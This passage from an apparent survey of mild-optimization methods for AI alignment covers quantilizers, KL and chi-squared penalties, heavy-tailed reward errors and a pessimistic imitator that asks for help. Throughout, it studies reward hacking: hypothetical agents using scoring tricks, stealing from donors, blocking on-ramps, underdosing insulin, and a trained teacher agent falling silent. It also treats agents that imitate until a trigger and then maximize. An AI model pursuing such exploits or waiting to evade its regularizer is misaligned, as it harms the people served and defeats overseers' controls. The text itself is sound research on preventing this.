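The simplest remedy is to choose at random among the answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 this is imitation, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, for one such method, the part of the score due to the reward model's errors levels off as n increases, whereas under best-of-n it grows without limit.

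Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, chooses λ or n by looking for the point where more selection stops improving the true reward. In one of their tests the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers, and a well-chosen λ still improved the true reward by about 10 percent over best-of-n once n reached 50 or so. But HedgeTune needs a sample of true rewards. Developers can often get these for everyday requests by asking a stronger model or a person to judge, but they may not know what to ask about for the harms that motivated the quantilizer.

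Soft selection helped the robots modestly. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. It made little difference when there were errors in object positions, and no single setting was best for every fault.

Yu and colleagues instead penalize answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtract its prediction error from the score. The error tends to be large for answers unlike the network's training data. On the mathematics problems, this kept accuracy at 81.1 percent with 512 draws. They prefer this method to keeping the whole distribution close to the base policy, which they think treats all unusual answers as equally suspect and so rejects some better ones. On the reasoning puzzles,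 though, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1 percent, so typicality was a better guide than reward when the reward model was this poor.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by its win rate, meaning how often its answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method on this measure, but too large an n still leads to reward hacking. Their variant penalizes answers that become more than M times as likely as in the base policy, and sets its threshold at the point that separates the top 1/M of proxy scores. This closely resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They prove that its performance doesn't decay as the number of draws increases, presumably because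 extra draws locate the threshold more accurately without moving it. The result partly answers how to build a quantilizer, at least when q is large enough for sampling. However, a win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so protection against disasters would still have to come from the cap M and from how rarely the base policy produces them.

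## KL-regularized policies: paying for departures from human behavior

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Developers of language models have more often used a penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far the agent departs from the base policy on average. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a reward model built from people's judgments. Some developers have since dropped the penalty.

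### The objective and its solution

The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the base policy

where λ (lambda) is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. The best policy is

agent(a) = base(a) × exp[reward(a)/λ] / Z

Z is the sum of base(a) × exp[reward(a)/λ] over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this "tilted" policy is the best one, rearrange its formula:

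reward(a) = λ ln[tilted(a)/base(a)] + λ ln Z

Now take any policy the agent might adopt and substitute this expression for the reward in the objective. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

objective = λ ln Z − λ × KL divergence of the agent from the tilted policy

The agent can't change the first term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two policies are identical, so the agent does best by adopting the tilted policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity and its one condition, that Z is finite. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run at a task, so an "action" can be a plan with many steps. But when chance also affects the run, the agent can tilt only its own choices.

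Suppose a fundraising agent can send the usual letter, send a better letter, or use a rare trick that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The table shows how often it chooses each option as the penalty weakens.

| | Reward | Base policy | λ = 5 | λ = 3 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letter | 1 | 90% | 87.7% | 82.1% | 37.5% | 0.005% |
| Better letter | 2 | 9.99% | 11.9% | 12.7% | 6.9% | 0.002% |
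| Trick | 20 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 55.6% | 99.99% |
| KL divergence in nats | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 4.45 | 9.21 |

As the penalty weakens, the trick quickly becomes the policy's most likely output. The better letter never becomes very likely, because a penalty weak enough to raise its probability raises the trick's probability far more.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies why trained models settle on a single strategy, derives a bound that explains the pattern. The agent chooses an action with base probability p at least half the time once that action's reward exceeds every other reward by λ × ln[(1 − p)/p]. The trick needs a lead of 9.2λ. If people used it a hundred times less often, the necessary lead would rise only to 13.8λ, so rarity gives little protection against a proxy that can make large errors.

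Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model with a fixed penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty stopped mattering, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They switched to a KL budget, which holds no matter how large the reward is. With a budget of one nat, the agent in the table could use the trick about 16 percent of the time, whether the reward was 20 or 20 million.

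### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(reward/λ) is the likelihood of the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Suppose 90 percent of the letters people write are honest, donors approve of 80 percent of honest letters and 20 percent of exaggerated ones, and a letter's reward is the logarithm of its chance of approval. With λ = 1, the agent writes an honest letter with probability

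0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97

This is also the share of honest letters among human letters that donors approve of, so the agent behaves like a person whose letter happened to win approval.

Halving λ raises the figure to 99 percent, the same effect as learning that two donors independently approved. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as certain, while a strong one gives only a modest update.

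Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why RLHF needs the KL penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, so the model would lose its variety. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for this training, and that it makes more sense to think of the model as a probability distribution to update than as an agent seeking reward.

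The policy is the same under either description, so the Bayesian one doesn't make it less goal-directed, but it does show how much the agent trusts its reward. At λ = 1, scoring 20 instead of 2 counts as evidence of e¹⁸ (about 66 million) to one in favor of the trick. No reward model is reliable enough to justify that. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on how to choose λ.

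### The same divergence, spent differently

A KL budget and a quantilizer can allow exactly the same divergence and still treat rare actions very differently. Suppose the budget is 10 nats and people take the highest-scoring action one time in a million. If the agent raises that action's probability to x and keeps everything else in its usual proportions, its divergence is

x ln(x/0.000001) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/0.999999]

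The KL divergence reaches 10 nats when x is about 0.76. The log probability ratio is then 13.5 for the rare action and −1.4 for everything else, which averages to 10 over the agent's own choices.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q). For a divergence of 10 nats, q must be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. A one-in-a-million action can become at most about 22,000 times as likely, which raises its probability to 2.2 percent.

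| How often people take the action | Highest probability with a 10-nat KL budget | Highest probability with a quantilizer, q = e⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| One time in a million | 76% | 2.2% |
| One time in a billion | 52% | 0.0022% |
| One time in a trillion | 39% | 0.0000022% |

The KL budget limits the average log ratio between the agent's and the human's action probabilities, so one ratio can be enormous if the others are small, whereas the quantilizer limits each ratio. Holding the one-in-a-million action to a probability of 2.2 percent would require cutting the KL budget to about 0.2 nats. For ordinary improvements, that budget allows roughly as much selection as discarding the worst 18 percent of human actions.

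No policy with the same KL divergence from human behavior earns more average proxy reward than the KL-regularized policy. It achieves this by taking into account how much better one action scores than another, while a quantilizer uses only the ranking. Ignoring the size of the scores discards useful information when they are accurate, but it protects against an exploit that produces an absurdly high score.

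### Which way to measure the distance

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two policies are compared. The usual version averages over the agent's own actions. Under this version, the agent never takes an action that people never take, whatever its reward, because the KL-regularized policy multiplies the action's base probability of zero by a finite number.

The opposite divergence averages over the base policy's actions, so it hardly responds to new behavior. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it as a penalty for giving too little probability to things the base policy does. Suppose an agent acts as people do half the time and otherwise does something no person would do. Its divergence is infinite in the usual direction but only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in the opposite one.

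*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the best policies under the two penalties. With the opposite one, the agent no longer multiplies base probabilities by an exponential. For actions that people sometimes take, the solution is

agent(a) = λ × base(a) / [m − reward(a)]

where m is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the fundraising agent discovers a fourth option that people never use, with a reward of 30. At λ = 5, the usual penalty keeps its probability at zero. Under the opposite penalty, m is 30, the three familiar options together get 17 percent, and the new one gets the remaining 83 percent.

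The usual direction of the KL divergence also somewhat discourages an agent from dropping precautions that almost everyone takes. If people run a safety check 99 times in 100, an agent that never runs it has a divergence of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If people run the check only half the time, that minimum falls to 0.69 nats.

Sensible actions can also incur very large penalties. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots to stay close to neural networks that had learned from experts. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks predicted a single movement with near certainty, without data to support it. If the agent's movement is one unit away from the predicted movement and both policies have a spread of σ, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats at a spread of 1 but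 5,000 nats at 0.01. The penalty therefore pulled the robots hardest toward the networks' worst predictions, and training became slow and unstable. They solved the problem by using a base policy whose uncertainty grows farther from the data.

Total variation distance is a simpler measure but much worse for safety. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes, so raising an action's probability from 0 to 5 percent counts the same as raising it from 50 to 55 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only the actions with the highest proxy reward become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly imitates a trusted person. In the earlier fundraising example, where theft raised the most money, an agent with a 5 percent limit would drain donors' bank accounts in 5 percent of its appeals. The average hidden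 cost would be at least $500,000 per appeal.

### When the proxy has heavy-tailed errors

The tilted policy exists only if Z is finite, and for some rewards it is not. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

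The proof shows how to build such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those scores then contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most

(c/t) × ln(1/chance that a human action scores above t)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. In the table, c = 10 and the assumed probability that a human action scores above t is 1/t³.

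| Threshold | Human chance of exceeding it | Agent's chance of exceeding it | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

All three policies raise the average proxy reward from 1.5 to more than 16. If the human probability fell exponentially with the threshold t, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay close to 10 nats at all three thresholds.

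If the true value has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't have a much higher average true value than people do, so nearly all of the extra reward must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that optimizing the proxy achieves no more than leaving the base policy alone. If hidden harms have a heavy tail, the same construction also gives a policy with a tiny divergence and enormous expected harm.

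The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. When Z is infinite, the penalized objective has no maximum, and the outcome depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that an agent with a fixed KL budget would probably let the quality of its ordinary work decline, because making its rare exploits more extreme would bring more reward.

The theorem does not apply when the reward is bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a budget of 0.02 nats. But a bounded reward can still be badly wrong, as with the fundraising trick, whose reward was only 20. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. If designers cap the rewards of a stock-trading agent, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

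Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If the error and the true value both have light tails and are independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve centered on 0, and a judge makes large random errors about answers between −1 and 1 but none about the rest. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling answers. As selection gets stronger, average quality levels off at 1, although the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the highest scores favor the better answers within the middling range.)

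Heavy-tailed errors can also be a problem for quantilizers. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting only actions that score above a higher and higher threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of the base policy, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error. A quantilizer with a very small q would be close to this limit.

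Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for exploits found a text that scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Changing the chat model to write that text 1 percent of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. These were small models that scored text, and agents whose rewards depend on events in the world may face heavier tails. A reward based on money raised could easily have a heavy tail, since a single gift can exceed all the others combined.

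### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly as the ratio becomes extreme. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = Σ agent(a) × [agent(a)/base(a)] − 1

Making a one-in-a-million action certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of almost a million. If an agent maximizes average reward minus λ × χ², its best policy is

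agent(a) = base(a) × [reward(a) − cutoff] / (2λ)

for actions whose reward exceeds a cutoff, and zero for all others. The reward now enters in a straight line instead of an exponential. In the fundraising example with λ = 0.1, the agent sends the usual letter 44 percent of the time and the better letter 55 percent, and uses the trick just under 1 percent. No KL penalty can produce this result, because the better letter never gets above 13 percent.

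In the 10-nat comparison, an agent with the same chi-squared divergence as the quantilizer could take the one-in-a-million action up to 15 percent of the time and the one-in-a-trillion action up to 0.015 percent of the time. These limits fall between those set by the quantilizer and the KL budget. For the heavy-tailed policies in the previous table, chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as KL divergence approaches zero.

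A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers that the base policy wrote, so it has little data on rare answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) start from this shortage in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and arrive at the same penalty. They prove that with a chi-squared term, an agent needs only enough comparisons to cover the policy it is trying to match, whereas other methods may need enough to cover every policy the agent could adopt. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The guarantee applies only to errors from too little data. If people consistently prefer confident falsehoods, more comparisons teach the agent that preference more accurately.

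Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that also covers a consistently wrong proxy. They require only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across what the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes while cars drive as people do. An agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves some cars waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

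true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that fits a given correlation and get a sharper bound, which is 0.46 in this case. With a correlation of 0.4, neither bound promises any gain.

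Both guarantees depend on a reliable estimate of the correlation r. A disaster that people cause once in a million actions could greatly lower r if it were bad enough, but designers who estimated r from 10,000 human actions would almost certainly miss it.

### Penalties on the situations an agent reaches

The chi-squared divergence in these two guarantees compares how often the agent and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. These frequencies can differ greatly even when the two policies choose similar actions in any given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated agent that manages insulin for people with diabetes and is trained on a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The agent gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so every dose looks normal, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the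 healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions barely affects this agent's score, so the penalty has to cover differences in the situations it reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on how much true reward is lost. In their simulations, penalties based on the situations the agent reaches mostly did better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a chatbot writes a single reply, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

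Penalties on situations are harder to apply because designers can't directly calculate how often an agent will reach each one. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish situations the agent reaches from those the base policy reaches, and its errors carry over into the penalty. Measuring situations also doesn't fix the weakness of KL divergence under heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so the form of the divergence still matters.

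### From KL to quantilizers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which includes most of the bounds discussed so far. Each has an order α, and higher orders give more weight to extreme ratios. Order 1 is KL divergence. Order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. For a budget of order α above 1, the best policy multiplies each base probability by a number proportional to

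[reward(a) − cutoff]^(1/(α − 1))

and drops every action below the cutoff. At order 2, the multiplier is linear in the reward, as under the chi-squared penalty. As the order rises, the exponent approaches zero and the size of the reward matters less. In the limit, every action above the cutoff gets the same multiplier, and the agent is a quantilizer. Designers can therefore choose any point between the two designs, depending on how much they trust the size of the scores.

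Zhang and colleagues prove that any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite at a fixed budget, for tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. They also show that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst of the heavy-tail problem, since its proxy reward grows only as a power of ln n. These theorems limit how far the proxy reward can inflate, but they don't guarantee that any of the increase reflects a real improvement.

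### Correcting the proxy where the agent will go

Designers can also keep the KL penalty and correct the proxy before training. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple model in which the base policy gives either good answers, worth 0, or bad ones, worth −1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and the proxy scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a score of 1. The proxy looks accurate because its average squared error over the base policy's answers is only 0.004. But an agent trained on it gives bad answers 13 percent of the time when the KL penalty's weight, λ, is 0.2, and 96 percent of the time when λ is 0.1.

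Experts would be slow to find the fault by checking more of the base policy's answers, since 999 in 1,000 are fine. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead use *envelope sampling*, which chooses answers to check according to the highest probability that an agent trained on any plausible version of the reward might give them. In their model, the number of checks needed no longer depends on how rare the bad answers are.

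Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound on the remaining loss multiplies the variance of the corrected proxy's error by the largest possible ratio of the probability that a trained agent gives an answer to the probability that experts check it. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on a similar ratio. Envelope sampling makes the largest ratio as small as possible. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the original proxy, which the researchers acknowledge designers usually can't verify.

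## When the base policy is only a learned guess about people

The guarantees of quantilizers and KL penalties apply to human behavior only if the base policy matches what people do. In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict them. The model may predict very well on average, but an agent that searches for high reward can come to rely on the rare cases where the model is wrong.

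### Close to the model, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues use coin tosses to show that an agent can be close to a model of a person without being close to the person. Suppose a trusted person's coin always lands heads. A model trained on many of the tosses still gives tails a probability of 1 percent, because a finite run of heads can't rule out tails. If an agent produces tails 2 percent of the time, its divergence from the model is 0.004 nats, less than the person's 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never does.

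Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other. (Total variation distance does obey it, but has the faults already described.) The way designers train predictors makes this worse. Training lowers the person's divergence from the model, which is an average over what the person does. The model is therefore penalized very little for leaving some probability on things the person never does, but without limit for ruling out something the person does.

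### A rule that waits

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns leftover probability on whole patterns of behavior, which an agent can exploit for much longer than a single coin toss. The theorem's predictor uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can fully carry out. It considers every program that might have produced the behavior seen so far. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and its weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicts.

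Suppose one program predicts a particular fundraiser well. A second program makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the charity's millionth letter, and then predicts whatever would raise the most money. Nothing the fundraiser does before that letter can change the programs' relative weights, because their predictions are identical until then. The second program is longer only by the code that recognizes the event, defines the reward and searches for the best plan. If that code took just 10 bits, the second program would have 1/1,024 of the first one's weight.

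An agent can imitate the model until the millionth letter without using any of its KL budget, and then start to maximize reward. Suppose the fundraiser would take each of the reward-maximizing actions one time in 100. The table shows what happens as the agent takes these actions one after another.

| Maximizing action | Model's weight on the second program beforehand | Divergence from the model, in nats | Divergence from the fundraiser, in nats |
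|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Second | 8.9% | 2.32 | 4.61 |
| Third | 90.7% | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 | 4.61 |
| Total for 1,000 actions | | 6.93 | 4,605 |

The model updates on the agent's own behavior, so each maximizing action is evidence for the second program. By the fourth, the model predicts maximizing with near certainty. Switching rules adds about 7 nats, and the agent adds almost nothing more by maximizing, however long it continues.

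The theorem generalizes this. For any new event and any computable reward, some policy comes as close as you like to the best possible score, with a divergence from the model of at most about

ln 2 × (bits to describe the event + bits to describe the reward + bits to specify the target score + a constant)

The constant depends on the programming language. The length of time for which the agent maximizes doesn't appear at all.

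More training data hardly helps. If the fundraiser writes the millionth letter as usual, the second program loses its weight, but a program that waits for the two-millionth letter is about as short. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A patient agent can therefore wait for an event that takes few bits to describe.

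The danger comes from combining such a model with an optimizer, so the theorem doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's defense of pure imitation. In the example, an agent that only sampled from the model would start to maximize about one time in 1,000. An agent with a KL budget of 1 nat could do so 22 percent of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence, choosing among whole courses of action, could do so at most 0.3 percent of the time. That limit is only relative to the model, though, and the fundraiser would never have started to maximize.

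The theorem's practical importance is less clear. A budget of 10 nats allows about 14 extra bits and a budget of 20 allows about 29, which isn't enough to describe most real events and rewards from scratch. So the theorem shows that switching uses a fixed amount of the budget, but not that this amount would fit within the budgets designers might choose. Real networks also don't perform Solomonoff induction, and may wrongly reject rules that an ideal reasoner would keep. Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic, but treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that a problem in such a model should worry us more as real systems get better at reasoning.

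### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mistral's Mixtral. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and the agent they trained played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a small language model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The base policy was Mixtral without further training, and the agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

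The agents learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the rating was neutral and the reward was 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many more of them fit into a conversation. The agents used a large part of their budgets on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit in more rewards, which again added divergence basically only once. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent fell silent less reliably, though it still used nearly its whole budget on silence.

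Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it picked the agent with more freedom to depart from Mixtral.

| Comparison | Picked as better | Picked as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against untrained Mixtral | 11% | 4% |
| 10-nat agent against untrained Mixtral | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% | 14% |

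A policy within 10 nats of human behavior could always show a habit only if people showed it in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the agent, although within 10 nats of Mixtral, was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how often real teachers respond with silence.

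A fixed budget allows less divergence per token in a longer conversation, but this did not make the agents safer when Cohen and colleagues trained them further on conversations of 512 tokens. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

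The theorem relies on reward maximization being a short rule, because a program can define the reward and search for actions that increase it. This step remains untested. Staying silent is also a short rule, and it probably received close to the most reward available, but it would be just as short if the reward penalized silence. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can adopt simple, unhumanlike behavior with little measured divergence from a learned imitator, but not that it can pursue a goal skillfully with similarly little divergence.

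The evidence is also thin. It comes from one task and a handful of training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Mixtral is now an old model. Language models also tend to continue any repetition they see, so the agent may have been able to stay silent while diverging unusually little from the base policy.

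One reader of Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial examples, images that a classifier gets wrong after changes so slight that people may not notice them. In both cases, an optimizer searches close to something normal and finds a point where a learned model fails. The reader suggested checking whether behavior looks normal at several scales, as some defenses for image classifiers do. After the first few turns, each empty message is likely under Mixtral, but a summary of the whole conversation would describe a teacher ignoring a student. Nobody has shown that such summaries would reliably reveal the agent's abnormal behavior.

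### An imitator that asks for help

The agent exploits probability that the model gives to things people never do. Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives those things no probability, if its assumptions hold. The policy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps many models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

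Suppose three models of a fundraiser are still plausible, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages their predictions by weight.

| Action | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to past donors | 60% | 65% | 55% | 61% | 55% |
| Hold a sponsored run | 30% | 25% | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| Ask an employer to match gifts | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9.9% | 9% |
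| Drain donors' accounts | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Ask the fundraiser | | | | | 11% |

Averaging the models gives theft a probability of one in 1,000, which a KL-regularized agent could greatly increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns theft zero probability because two plausible models do, so no agent with a finite KL budget relative to that imitator can steal.

A setting called α (alpha) determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. In the example, all three count if α is 0.1 or less. A smaller α lets in more models, which makes the imitator safer but leads to more questions.

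The guarantee depends on the true model of the person staying on the plausible list. If that model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops off is at most α/w. As long as it stays on, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so an agent that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

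When the plausible models disagree about everything, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and an agent regularized to it can't act. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent ask a person instead of choosing an action itself. Designers could score an unfinished task as zero, which would encourage the agent to act whenever its budget permits.

### How often it would have to ask

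An imitator that always asked would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that questions become rarer. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. This still allows an unlimited number of questions. For example, the probability of asking could fall as slowly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, the probability would be 0.4 percent and the imitator would have asked about 6,600 questions.

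Their small demonstration went much better than the theory requires. The imitator took over from an employee of an expensive travel agency who picks four features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, for each of three fussy clients. A client quits when the recommendations clearly stop matching the client's tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, or about one for every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

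If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 10⁵⁰. The sum couldn't have exceeded 32,768 anyway, because no probability exceeds 1. The demonstration is encouraging about the method, but the theorem gives designers no useful estimate of how many questions to expect. The limit grows with the cube of 1/α, and α has to be well below the true model's starting weight, which designers must guess. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest that having the imitator watch the person for a while first would usually raise that weight a great deal.

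They also assume that the true model of the person is among the candidates, which they concede is often unrealistic. Some strong assumption seems unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that when mistakes can be irreversible, any learning method in general either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can approach zero. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts as usual when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The designers then need a measure of closeness that puts dangerous situations far from safe ones.

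### Doubts about the pessimistic imitator

Michael Cohen presented the design to other AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and a long debate followed. Paul Christiano worried mainly about the number of bad models, which predict the person correctly until an important moment and then predict something harmful. Christiano argued that if a full model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising if the shortest bad model were 100 bits shorter than the intended one. Bad models could then outweigh the intended one by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and if each went wrong at a different moment, the imitator might have to ask more questions than anyone could answer.

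Cohen expected the true model to be simpler than a bad one, since a bad model has to compute both what the person would do and when to stop predicting it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Cohen also pointed out that one question exposes every model that is wrong at that moment, so many bad models needn't mean many questions, though this helps only if their errors coincide. Christiano thought capable bad models would avoid erring when the imitator was likely to ask, while Cohen saw no reason for any one of them to help the others by erring at a different time. They didn't settle the matter, and it is hard to see what evidence could before somebody builds such an imitator.

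Christiano's second worry was that checking a huge number of models for every action could take far too much computation, since efficient learning methods mostly run a single model. His third was that many systems might stop to ask at the same time. An agent running an electricity grid can't always wait for an answer.

Evan Hubinger objected that developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating over many models. They adjust one network step by step, which doesn't produce a list of plausible alternative models. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or with added noise, and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and that this probably gets worse as networks get larger. If so, they might all select the same harmful action,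 and the system would not ask before taking it.

Cohen and colleagues are cautious about such groups of networks for a similar reason. They consider them a possible step forward but are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important alternatives. Their July 2025 paper still described the pessimistic imitator as a theoretical alternative, and nobody appears to have built one for a language model.

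### Two recent relatives

A method that developers can already run uses agreement between models in a similar way. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and has it write an answer. It then calculates how likely each model was to write that answer, and accepts it with a probability equal to

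average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

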